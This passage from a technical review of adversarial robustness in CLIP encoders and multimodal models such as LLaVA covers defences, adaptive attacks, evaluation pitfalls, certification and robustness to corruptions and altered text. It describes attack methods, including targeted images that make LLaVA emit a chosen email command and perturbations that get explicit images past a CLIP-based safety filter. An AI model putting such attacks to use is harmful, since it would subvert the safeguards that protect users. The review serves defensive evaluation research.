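They also tested whether the wording of the prompt can protect LLaVA. Two prompts warned the model that the image might be, or certainly was, adversarially altered, and two others put random characters or a random sentence before the question. An earlier study by Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that such changes help, but it used a weaker attack. Against the stronger attack, the changes gave ordinary LLaVA only marginal gains. This is unsurprising, because a warning can't restore visual information that the encoder has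 already lost. The same prompts helped somewhat more when LLaVA used a robust encoder.

### Attackers who know about the defence

The standard test for these methods generates attack images against plain CLIP, then shows them to the defended system. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) uses this test for TTC, R-TPT and its own method, and defends it as realistic because attackers can download the public model but may not know what a particular operator has added. That argument is reasonable for images prepared in advance for many targets, but the test is a poor basis for claiming general robustness, since the defences are published and a determined attacker can try each of them.

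Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks have broken test-time defences for conventional classifiers. They describe an adaptive attack on TTC that approximates the counterattack with a single step and computes gradients through it, but report no results for it. *ATAC* (2025) later ran adaptive attacks at 4/255 against TTC and against its own defence, which uses altered copies of the image to correct the embedding. Both defences lost most of their robustness, although ATAC kept considerably more than TTC.

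R-TPT has no comparable published test. Sheng and colleagues found that the defence still worked against other types of attack and with other prompt templates, but they made all the attack images without taking the defence into account. Most of R-TPT's robustness comes from averaging over random views, which EOT was designed to attack, so an EOT attack would probably lower R-TPT's scores too.

### The cost of each query

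Robust fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once, but the resulting encoder takes no longer to run than the original. Test-time defences add computation for every image, including the great majority that nobody has attacked. R-TPT took 0.58 seconds per image with 64 views on a consumer graphics card, or almost a week for a million images. With 16 views it took 0.20 seconds, and robust accuracy on a dataset of human actions fell only from 41.0% to 40.0%. *SS-TPT* (2026), a successor that scores the quality of each view, also reports strong robustness with few views.

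TTC must run the encoder at least twice to compute τ, and it adds two to five forward and backward passes for each image it flags as suspicious. Random noise takes almost no extra compute, so it is the easiest of the three to justify.

A test-time defence alone makes most sense for an operator who can't change the encoder, for instance because no robust version exists, and who is mainly worried about adversarial images made against the public model. If a robust encoder is available, it already handles such images well, as Schlarmann and colleagues' transfer tests showed.

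Adding a test-time defence to a robust encoder is safer than relying on the defence alone, because an attacker who defeats the defence still has to defeat the encoder. The addition is worthwhile mainly for lightly trained encoders such as FARE, where the TTC counterattack added almost 14 points. Nobody has measured how much of that gain remains when the attacker computes gradients through the encoder and the counterattack together.

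## How far can the reported robustness numbers be trusted?

Robust encoders have outperformed ordinary CLIP under every serious attack at small radii, so the main finding is reliable, but the exact scores are much less so. In tests by Malik and colleagues at a radius of 8/255, LLaVA with FARE⁴ averaged 39.0 CIDEr on captioning after a single run of APGD and only 13.0 after a stronger, staged attack.

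Both figures are upper bounds. Let s be the score of the model's output for an image, δ₁ the change that one attack finds, and δₐ the changes that several attacks find. Then

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}s(x+\delta)\ \le\ \min_{a}\,s(x+\delta_a)\ \le\ s(x+\delta_1)$$

The left side is the true worst case, which nobody can compute exactly for a network of this size. Running more attacks can lower the measured score toward this value but never below it.

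### The staged attack

Schlarmann and colleagues designed the staged procedure to save computation as well as to do more damage. Each COCO photograph comes with five human captions, and the attack uses them in turn:

1. It runs APGD for 100 steps at half precision (with 16-bit numbers) to make the first caption as improbable as possible.
2. It scores the model's new caption and sets the image aside if the CIDEr score is below 10. It then attacks the surviving images using the second caption, and so on.
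3. It attacks the images that survive all five rounds again at single precision (32-bit numbers), starting from the most damaging change so far.

On question-answering tasks, the attack uses the five most common human answers and stops only when the score reaches zero. It also tries to make the model answer "Maybe" or "Word".

Using several captions matters because an attack that stops a model from writing "a dog runs on a beach" may still let it write "a brown dog by the sea", which CIDEr also rewards. SAFT reports a similar problem in classification, where an attack on one class description often left the image's match with other descriptions intact. Precision matters because 16-bit numbers keep only about three significant digits, so small gradients can round to zero.

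Schlarmann and colleagues ran both this staged attack and their group's earlier attack on 200 COCO images at 4/255. OpenFlamingo with FARE⁴ scored 55.6 under the earlier attack and 21.7 under the staged one. The staged attack took 40 minutes, compared with about five hours for the earlier one. The earlier attack used single precision throughout, so the extra captions and repeated attempts probably explain most of the difference in scores.

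With ordinary CLIP, the same two attacks left scores of 2.9 and 1.1. Both seem to break the undefended model, and the weakness of the earlier attack appears only on a robust encoder. An attack should therefore be able to break ordinary CLIP, but doing so doesn't show that it is strong enough to test a robust encoder. The single APGD run in Malik and colleagues' tests fails even this check on question answering, because LLaVA with ordinary CLIP still answered 26.3% of VQAv2 correctly at 8/255. The staged attack reduced this to zero.

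A weak attack can also hide a difference in robustness between encoders. On four question-answering datasets at 8/255, LLaVA scored 25.9% with FARE⁴ and 25.8% with AdvXL-H under the single run, but 14.2% and 21.3% under the staged attack.

### Why targeted attacks need thousands of steps

A targeted attack has to produce a whole sentence, so stopping it early can make a model look safer than it is. Schlarmann and colleagues tested six target sentences against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP at a radius of 2/255. The attack succeeded in 59.3% of 150 attempts with 500 steps and in all of them with 10,000. The 500-step attack produced the target insult for all 25 images but the target email command for only seven, which could wrongly suggest that LLaVA resists dangerous commands at this radius without any defence.

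At 4/255, 500 steps were enough to break ordinary CLIP every time, so the number of steps needed depends on how hard the attack is. Attacks on robust encoders may need more steps, but the published comparison of 500 and 10,000 steps covers only ordinary CLIP. The failure of all 150 attacks on FARE⁴ would be more convincing if the target sentence's probability had stopped rising well before step 10,000.

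### Why scores from different papers don't compare

When LLaVA uses the FARE⁴ encoder and is attacked at 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues report a COCO score of 40.9, ΔCLIP's developers report 52.8, and Malik and colleagues report 67.2. The first two groups tested on different random samples of images. Malik and colleagues used a single APGD run and a version of FARE⁴ that they had retrained for 336-pixel images.

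Classification papers differ even more. For example, *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) trains its prompt-tuning method, CLBP, at 1/255 and tests it at 4/255. The table gives the main zero-shot settings for CLBP and four other recent methods.

| Method | Encoder | Training images | Test radius | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-AFT (2025) | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 4/255 | AutoAttack |
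| SAFT (2026) | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 100-step PGD, AutoAttack |
| AdvFLYP (2026) | ViT-B/32 | Web images | 1/255 | PGD, AutoAttack |
| CLBP (2026) | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 100-step PGD |
| TRAG (2026) | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 2/255 | Two APGD attacks |

Changing the perturbation radius alone can reverse a ranking of encoders. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* repeats its comparison at four radii, training each encoder at the radius used to test it, and averages the results over 16 datasets.

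| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 38.4% | 26.3% | 18.9% | 14.0% |
| FARE | 38.7% | 29.3% | 22.8% | 17.9% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.7% | 32.0% | 22.6% | 17.6% |
| TRAG | 44.4% | 35.1% | 28.1% | 22.2% |

A result at one radius is weak evidence about results at another. PMG-AFT leads FARE by 4 points at 1/255 but is slightly behind at 4/255. TeCoA, the oldest of these methods, scores higher at 1/255 than TRAG does at 2/255.

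Readers can't tell exactly what researchers ran from the name of an attack alone. The CLBP paper uses "AutoAttack" to mean only AutoAttack's two APGD attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that the original TeCoA tests used an untargeted form of the DLR loss, which is weaker than the targeted form in AutoAttack. The targeted form pushes the image towards particular wrong classes, so it can find errors that the untargeted form misses.

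Random sampling adds further error. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 1,000 images per classification dataset, as did *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which adds a robust text encoder to CLIP. At that sample size, FARE⁴'s average of 32.4% over 13 datasets at 4/255 has a 95% interval of about 0.7 points either way. LLaVA is usually tested on 500 images per task, and a question-answering score near 30% is uncertain by about 4 points. Many papers claim improvements smaller than this. Attacking all encoders on the same images would reduce the error, but some papers reuse older scores instead. All 12 LLaVA scores that Liu and colleagues give for TeCoA² match Schlarmann and colleagues' to the decimal, which would be almost impossible with newly sampled images.

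### Safe because it ignores the picture

A model that described every image as "a photograph" would be useless, yet it would resist all targeted attacks, and no attack could lower its score. Milder versions of this problem occur in real results. For example, FARE⁴ scores about 50% on PCAM with or without an attack, which is chance level on this two-class dataset.

Targeted success rates also don't count wrong captions that lack the target sentence, so the caption scores that ΔCLIP's developers reported alongside them are useful. A score for a blank image would show how much of the remaining performance comes from guessing.

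### Have other groups confirmed the results?

Several groups have retested the best-known encoders, and their results agree fairly well when the training is similar. With ViT-B/32 at 1/255, Schlarmann and colleagues measured average robust accuracy of 38.0% for FARE and 38.2% for TeCoA. TRAG's developers measured 38.7% and 38.4%, and *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* reports 37.2% and 37.6% under AutoAttack. AdvFLYP's developers, however, measured only 21.0% for FARE. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* confirms that FARE's robust accuracy drops quickly beyond its training radius, from 44.6% at 2/255 to 18.6% at 4/255.

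Each of these groups was presenting its own defence, so it had more reason to tune that defence carefully than to tune FARE or to look for the attack that damages its own defence most. The choice of attack can also change how defences compare. Under an earlier attack, a captioning score was 43.9 with TeCoA and 51.1 with FARE. *PA-Attack* (2026) lowered these scores to 25.8 and 47.5.

Robust CLIP encoders don't seem to have a shared leaderboard like RobustBench. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests 22 models, including four FARE and two TeCoA encoders, under one protocol, but it uses naturally difficult images and misleading text rather than optimised pixel changes.

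### Could the attacks be failing for the wrong reason?

An encoder may survive an attack because its gradients don't help the attacker find harmful changes that exist within the radius, a problem called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes how a defence can cause it by making gradients incorrect or random. One warning sign is a single-step attack that does more damage than a multi-step one. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024) used this sign to argue that conventional adversarial training causes masking when it trains only prompts.

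Among CLIP defences, TGA-ZSR has the most doubtful robustness numbers, because its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack in one retest. FARE's numbers look more trustworthy. Direct attacks on it do far more damage than adversarial images made on another system, and its accuracy keeps falling as the perturbation radius grows, as one would expect if attacks can use its gradients effectively. Malik and colleagues also tried two other attack losses on their most robust version of LLaVA and got results consistent with APGD's, though these attacks use gradients too.

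Square Attack is the part of AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients, so papers that run only the two APGD attacks leave out the most direct check for gradient masking. That check matters for surprising results like CLBP's. After training at 1/255 with 16 labelled images per class, CLBP kept 68.9% accuracy on pictures of cat and dog breeds at 4/255. FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴ kept 50.7% and 55.2% with a larger encoder and training at 4/255, though they didn't train on the labelled images. CLBP's developers take their AutoAttack results as evidence of intrinsic robustness, but a test with Square Attack would make the claim much stronger.

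### Guarantees instead of attacks

Certification avoids the problem of weak attacks by proving a lower bound on robustness. The main technique is randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and combines the outputs. If one class wins by a large enough margin, no change to the image below a certain size can alter the result. This guarantee holds with high statistical confidence, but the method requires running the encoder many times per image.

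Certifying CLIP poses an extra difficulty because users can write new classes at any time. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) treats a classifier with a new prompt as a slightly altered version of one already certified, which avoids most of the computation needed to certify it from scratch.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the embedding itself. Their smoothed encoder outputs the average embedding f̂ over noisy copies of the image, where the noise has standard deviation σ. Let f be the original encoder and c the average cosine between its embeddings of the clean image and of the noisy copies. With Ŝ = (1 + c)/2 and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, every altered image x′ within Euclidean distance ε of x satisfies

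$$\cos\big(\hat f(x'),f(x)\big)\ \ge\ 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

as long as Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) exceeds ε/σ. Suppose that c is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The theorem then guarantees a cosine of at least 0.5 for all changes up to a distance of 0.49.

That distance is very small. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by 4/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1. A guarantee up to 0.49 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to about 0.3/255, less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. A cosine of 0.5 is also a weak guarantee for classification. In the earlier example, where dog leads wolf by 0.03 and the two texts have a cosine of 0.76, the embedding's cosine with the original would have to stay above 0.999 to guarantee the label.

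Smoothing helps against Euclidean attacks. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that applying it directly to CLIP raised average robust accuracy from 4.0% to 24.7% at a distance of 0.5. Guarantees for a complete multimodal language model are still far off. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains that certification suits the encoder, but the way the model combines image and text and writes its answer remains hard to certify.

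### Judging robustness from one gradient

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposed Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), a measure that needs no attack. It computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, converts both this pattern and the photograph into edge maps, and scores how much the two maps overlap. The idea is that a robust model is sensitive mainly along object outlines, while a fragile one is sensitive in scattered places.

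SGA ranked five LLaVA systems in 104 seconds using ten unlabelled images. Across all the groups of models tested, it agreed with the PGD or AutoAttack ranking on about 84% of model pairs. For the LLaVA systems alone, agreement was about 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even this agreement is hard to interpret, because the PGD attack used as a reference for LLaVA was weak. At 8/255, LLaVA with ordinary CLIP still answered 57.6% of the questions correctly under PGD, but none under the staged attack. The reference ranking also depends on small gaps, such as the one between FARE⁴ (91.1%) and Sim-CLIP⁴ (89.5%), which is about 11 questions out of 686.

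SGA has 4,608 possible settings. When Wang and colleagues chose the settings that best matched the known order, agreement for LLaVA rose to over 99%. But five models can be ordered in only 120 ways, so a near-perfect match is not strong evidence when there are thousands of settings to choose from. When the settings were not chosen this way, SGA usually ranked TeCoA⁴ fifth of seven CLIP encoders, while PGD ranked it first.

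Developers might also learn to raise the SGA score directly. *CLIPAG* (2023) describes fine-tuning CLIP so that its gradients follow meaningful shapes, and states that robustness is not the aim. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for better alignment might also improve robustness. Attacking a model trained this way could test that. For now, SGA may help to decide which of many encoders to attack first, and its developers recommend it for this kind of screening, not as a replacement for attacks.

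### What a sound evaluation would report

A sound evaluation would attack every encoder on the same images, at the same resolution and at several radii, including some well above the training radius. It would use the full AutoAttack for classification and the staged attack for captions and questions, and increase the number of steps until the scores stopped falling. If accuracy stayed high at very large radii, the attack would probably be faulty. Any test-time defence would also need to be tested against an adaptive attack because, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge, such attacks have broken similar defences.

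Next to each score under attack, the report would give the clean score, the score for a blank image and a confidence interval for the difference between encoders. For targeted attacks, it would give caption quality alongside the success rate. Publishing the attacked images and the encoder's weights would let other groups start from the best attack so far and try to lower the score further.

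## How do robust encoders behave outside the attacks they were trained on?

Adversarial training makes an encoder less sensitive to small changes in pixel values, but its other effects are mixed. Fine-tuned encoders such as FARE do worse than ordinary CLIP on foggy pictures, unusual photographs and objects with misleading labels, but better at identifying which of two pictures looks more like a third. These encoders don't protect against altered text, because that also requires a robust text encoder.

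### Fog, blur and noise

In Robust-LLaVA, Malik and colleagues applied 15 common corruptions to COCO photographs at five levels of severity. They measured the percentage by which LLaVA's caption score fell from the mildest level to the most severe. The table gives these drops for seven of the corruptions and the average over all 15.

| Corruption | CLIP | FARE⁴ | Sim-CLIP⁴ | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
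| Brightness | 3.9% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 7.2% |
| Fog | 14.5% | 84.3% | 82.0% | 56.7% |
| Low contrast | 31.2% | 94.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Defocus blur | 26.6% | 61.4% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| Glass blur | 58.9% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 48.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9% | 55.7% | 49.1% | 27.9% |
| JPEG compression | 10.7% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| Average of all 15 | 24.3% | 51.6% | 49.0% | 34.2% |

On corrupted images, LLaVA loses about half its score on average with FARE⁴, twice as much as with ordinary CLIP. Even random noise does more damage with FARE⁴ than with CLIP, although FARE trains the encoder to resist small adversarial changes. AdvXL-G, the largest adversarially pretrained encoder, does better than FARE⁴ on every corruption except low contrast, and its drop is smaller than CLIP's on five of the 15 corruptions.

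Fog and low contrast may be so harmful because they shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels. If a corruption cuts contrast to a twentieth, a difference of 100 brightness levels becomes a difference of five. An encoder that has learned to ignore changes of up to four levels may treat much of the picture as noise. This would explain why all three robust encoders fail on low contrast, but nobody has tested it directly.

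The drops don't show which system writes the best captions. A fall from 100 to 50 counts the same as a fall from 20 to 10, and the drops leave out any damage already done at the mildest level. AdvXL-G also had advantages over FARE⁴, because it is about three times as large and Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA around it. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes tests of 84 ordinary CLIP models by Tu and colleagues, in which the type of encoder also strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

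### Difficult photographs and misleading labels

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, an audit from April 2026, tested 22 models on images that are difficult even without optimised pixel changes. Six were robust versions of CLIP from FARE and TeCoA, none of them adversarially pretrained. The others were four ordinary CLIP models and four each from the SigLIP2, PaliGemma2 and BLIP2 families. SigLIP2 is a newer image-text encoder trained with a different contrastive loss, while PaliGemma2 and BLIP2 combine a vision encoder with a language model.

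The audit used three kinds of difficult image:

- **Misleading text.** RTA-100 contains 1,000 photographs of objects with a wrong word attached, for example on a sticker or a handwritten label. Another set adds wrong class names digitally to ImageNet pictures.
- **Natural mistakes.** ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that standard classifiers get wrong and people get right about 90% of the time.
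- **Generated animals.** A search program evolved prompts for an image generator, such as one about green dogs in clothes on a foggy day, and kept those whose pictures most often fooled a classifier.

Robust CLIP scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, below ordinary CLIP on both, although the two models did about equally well on standard ImageNet. Ordinary CLIP was weakest on the generated animals, scoring 38.3%. SigLIP2 had the best results overall.

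The auditors also tested question answering and segmentation, which means marking the part of a picture that a phrase describes. They used the standard datasets VQAv2 and PhraseCut, made versions with misleading text, and added new annotations to ImageNet-A and the generated animals. All the model families did worse on the difficult versions, and the auditors conclude that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

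The classification results are the strongest evidence here. For the other two tasks, the auditors attached extra networks to the frozen encoders, and the paper doesn't describe retraining those networks for the robust versions. If the networks had learned to use ordinary CLIP's features, a robust encoder would do worse simply because its features differ. SigLIP2's question-answering results come from PaliGemma2, which includes a full language model, so they don't compare the encoders alone.

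The RTA-100 score doesn't prove that misleading words distract robust CLIP more, because FARE recognises some objects less well. FARE also reads text badly, which should make a wrong label less distracting. Testing the same objects with and without the wrong labels would separate distraction from weaker recognition. In the auditors' attention maps, robust CLIP's attention was smoother than ordinary CLIP's, but the added words still affected it.

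Fine-tuning on ImageNet causes some of the loss on unusual photographs, even without attacks. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports results for CLIP ViT-B/16 after several kinds of ordinary fine-tuning. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet's classes.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 50.1% | 77.6% |
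| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3% | 36.6% | 65.6% |
| FLYP (fine-tuning with CLIP's contrastive loss) | 82.6% | 48.1% | 71.4% |
| WiSE-FT (average of original and fine-tuned weights) | 82.5% | 47.6% | 75.1% |

Standard fine-tuning reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A by about a quarter. In the ΔCLIP tests, FARE⁴, a larger encoder, lost about two thirds. Adversarial training therefore seems to cause most of FARE's loss, though the fine-tuning method may account for some of it. FLYP and WiSE-FT avoided most of the accuracy loss on ImageNet-A, so similar methods might help robust encoders.

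The audit's conclusion may not apply to adversarially pretrained encoders, because ΔCLIP did about as well on ImageNet-A as a smaller, ordinary OpenCLIP model.

### Judging which pictures look alike

Robust encoders can also be better than ordinary CLIP on clean images. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) compared encoders with human judgements of similarity. In each test, people chose which of two pictures looked more like a reference picture. The encoder's choice is the picture whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity with the reference's embedding. Guessing would match the human choice 50% of the time.

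The researchers used two datasets, NIGHTS and BAPPS. NIGHTS contains detailed synthetic pictures that differ in features such as pose, colour, shape and number of objects. BAPPS contains small patches of photographs with various distortions. The researchers attacked the reference picture with 100 APGD steps, using either the usual ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 or an ℓ2 (Euclidean) radius of 3. The robust encoders were trained on ImageNet, only against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network, unlike the vision transformers used in most of this work.

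| Encoder | NIGHTS, clean | BAPPS, clean | NIGHTS, ℓ∞ | BAPPS, ℓ∞ | NIGHTS, ℓ2 | BAPPS, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 65.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FARE, ViT-L/14 | 87.2% | 73.2% | 65.4% | 14.2% | 52.2% | 4.9% |
| TeCoA, ViT-L/14 | 89.1% | 74.0% | 74.9% | 21.5% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE, ConvNeXt-B | 90.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% | 19.0% | 66.1% | 6.0% |
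| TeCoA, ConvNeXt-B | 92.3% | 74.1% | 81.9% | 26.8% | 78.5% | 15.8% |

On clean images, robust training improved agreement with people by 3 to 8 points for all four CLIP encoders tested, with both training methods and on both datasets, NIGHTS and BAPPS. On NIGHTS, the ConvNeXt-B trained with TeCoA beat an ensemble of three ordinary encoders that scored 90.8% without special training. Under attack, robust training protected the encoders well on NIGHTS but poorly on BAPPS, where they all scored well below chance.

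Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that tiny pixel changes can alter, leaving features more closely tied to meaning. People can't see those changes, so they don't use such features to compare pictures. Earlier research on image classifiers found that robust models rely more on shape and less on texture, as people do. Nie and colleagues found that FARE's input layer responds more to smooth shapes, which fits this account.

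Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet can't explain FARE's improvement, because without attacks FARE's loss would be zero from the start and there would be nothing to learn. This argument doesn't apply to TeCoA, whose loss also rewards correct labels on clean images.

The robust encoders' advantage on clean images largely disappears after training on human judgements. When Croce and colleagues fine-tuned the ConvNeXt-B encoders on NIGHTS, ordinary CLIP scored 95.4%, FARE 95.3% and TeCoA 95.0%. Before fine-tuning, ordinary CLIP evidently contains the information needed for these comparisons but gives too much weight to other features. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the fine-tuned CLIP still scored 0.0%, while FARE scored 85.6%.

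These results are compatible with the audit's. Comparing two pictures with a third doesn't require naming anything, so an encoder can lose the details it needs to recognise an unusual object and still judge overall similarity well.

Similarity can be used to filter explicit images. Croce and colleagues gave each query picture the label of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 labelled examples. They then altered explicit pictures by up to 8/255 to get them labelled safe, without giving the attacker access to those examples. The attack cut ordinary CLIP's accuracy on explicit pictures from 91.6% to 4.2%, and FARE's from 92.2% to 75.0%.

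The detector that the organisation LAION used to remove 176 million images from its public dataset is a small classifier on top of ordinary CLIP. An attacker who knew only the CLIP encoder reduced the detector's accuracy on explicit images from 99.6% to 28.2%, and one with full access reduced it to zero. Rejecting an image if either LAION's detector or the FARE-based one flagged it kept accuracy under the first attack at 91.0%. However, the combined system also rejected about 10% of unaltered safe images, compared with 2% for LAION's detector alone.

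These robustness figures are more trustworthy than many in classification papers. Croce and colleagues checked their similarity tests with Square Attack, which found nothing that the gradient attacks had missed. Using more attack steps didn't lower the scores much, and very large perturbations reduced accuracy to zero, as expected.

### Attacks with a different limit

The ℓ2 results also test whether protection extends to attacks with a different kind of limit. An ℓ2 (Euclidean) distance of 3 lets an attacker change every value of a 224-by-224 image by about 2/255, which is well within the robust encoders' training radius. The same limit also lets the attacker change just nine values from the darkest possible to the brightest. Any extra danger therefore comes from concentrating the change in fewer values.

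On NIGHTS, the ViT-L/14 version of FARE had 65.4% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack but 52.2% under the ℓ2 attack. TeCoA lost less, falling from 74.9% to 72.1%. The AdvXL classifiers also kept much of their accuracy under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. So ℓ∞ training protects against some other small changes, but how much depends on the encoder and the task.

A patch attack is more extreme because it changes one small area of the image without any limit on pixel values. An attacker could print such a patch and stick it on an object. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results are weak evidence of robustness to patches, since even a patch 10 pixels wide can move an image much further than the distances in these tests. The audit's closest test to a patch attack is RTA-100, on which robust CLIP did badly, but its stickers carry readable words rather than optimised patterns.

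### Small changes to the text

All the robust encoders so far protect only the image side of CLIP. In June 2025, *Robustness in Both Domains* introduced LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), which applies FARE's idea to the text encoder. For a sentence S, it minimises

$$\max_{d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S')\le k}\ \|\psi_{\text{Org}}(S)-\psi(S')\|^2$$

where ψ is the text encoder in training and ψ_Org is a frozen copy of the original. The Levenshtein distance d_Lev counts how many characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn S into S′. LEAF trains with k = 1.

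Characters can't change gradually, so PGD doesn't work on text. LEAF's attack tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the embedding furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and again keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. This takes 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences, compared with 15 seconds for the faster version of an earlier attack, Charmer. Training with either attack gives almost the same robustness.

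LEAF also rejects changes that create new English words. Changing a single character can turn "bear" into "beer", and an encoder that learned to treat these as the same would no longer distinguish their meanings. This rule raised accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 65.5% to 72.6%, still slightly below the 74.7% of the robust image encoder with the original text encoder.

LEAF's developers then tested every combination of ordinary and robust encoders. They attacked ImageNet images at 2/255 and changed one character in each article from AG-News, a news dataset with four topics. CLIP classified an article by comparing its embedding with those of four pictures, one for each topic. The table gives the results for ViT-L/14.

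| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Robust (FARE²) | Ordinary | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Ordinary | Robust (LEAF) | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Robust (FARE²) | Robust (LEAF) | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Each robust encoder protects only against attacks on its own type of input, image or text, and combining the two reduces performance only slightly. The two larger CLIP models in the LEAF experiments, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, showed the same pattern. However, the experiments covered attacks on the image or the text but not both together, and they didn't include attacks that replace whole words.

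Robust text encoders also help in search and image generation. In the search test, an attacker changed characters in a query to make it resemble an unrelated sentence, and the score is the share of queries for which CLIP ranked the right COCO picture first. The generation score measures how well pictures from Stable Diffusion XL match the original captions.

| Task and encoders | No change | One character | Two characters |
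|---|---|---|---|
| Search, ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14 | 49.1% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Search, robust CLIP ViT-L/14 | 48.7% | 45.1% | 40.2% |
| Generation, ordinary text encoders | 31.9 | 28.3 | 24.7 |
| Generation, robust text encoders | 31.8 | 29.4 | 27.1 |

With the ordinary text encoder, changing two characters in the prompt made an older version of Stable Diffusion draw a footballer instead of a grizzly bear. Larger encoders lose more search accuracy when they are made robust. The robust ViT-g/14 model ranked the right picture first for 56.0% of unaltered queries, compared with 60.6% for the ordinary one.

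LEAF also makes it easier to recover a sentence from its embedding. Its developers started with random words and used gradients to adjust them to match a target embedding. With ViT-L/14, this recovered 46.4% of the words in the original captions from the LEAF encoder and 34.4% from the ordinary one, though often in the wrong order. Croce and colleagues found a similar effect with images. Optimising a grey picture to match a photograph's embedding produced a recognisable version of the photograph with a robust encoder, but only noise with ordinary CLIP. This helps researchers see what an encoder has learned, but could be a drawback for anyone who stores embeddings to keep the original text or pictures private.

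### Newer encoders and models

Most of the evidence about robust encoders in multimodal language models comes from CLIP's ViT-L/14 and LLaVA-1.5. Even in June 2026, Malik and colleagues used only LLaVA-1.5 and a version of OpenFlamingo. They reported only the average of clean scores and scores under attack at 8/255, and AdvXLCLIP-L had a higher average than both CLIP and FARE⁴ on every OpenFlamingo task. OpenFlamingo feeds image information into its language model differently from LLaVA, so this is some evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on LLaVA's design.

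FARE's training method should work on newer encoders because it needs no text. Croce and colleagues used it on DINO, an encoder trained on images alone, and raised its accuracy on attacked NIGHTS images from 1.1% to 72.2%. The LEAF paper used it on ViT-H/14, whose accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 77.2% to 76.8%. Under attack at 2/255, the retrained encoder's accuracy was 48.4%.

The auditors tested only the ordinary versions of SigLIP2 and PaliGemma2, and only on natural variation, so SigLIP2's good results don't show that it resists pixel attacks. They also don't show whether adversarial training would reduce SigLIP2's lead on unusual photographs, as it seems to have reduced CLIP's accuracy.

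There is less evidence for multimodal models from 2025. AdPO made Qwen2.5-VL more robust, and R-Adapt did the same for Qwen3-VL, but both results come from the methods' own developers. Malik and colleagues didn't include either model in their staged attacks or jailbreak tests.

Adding a robust vision encoder beside an ordinary one gives almost no protection, because an attacker only has to change the vectors from the weakest encoder. In Robust-LLaVA, Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both AdvXL-G and ordinary CLIP. On clean images, this pair scored 125.9 on COCO, compared with 110.4 for AdvXL-G alone. Under a single APGD attack at 4/255, the pair scored 18.1, compared with 93.2 for AdvXL-G alone and 12.4 for CLIP alone. Pairing AdvXL-G with FARE⁴ gave 64.8 under attack, close to the 61.1 of FARE⁴ alone.
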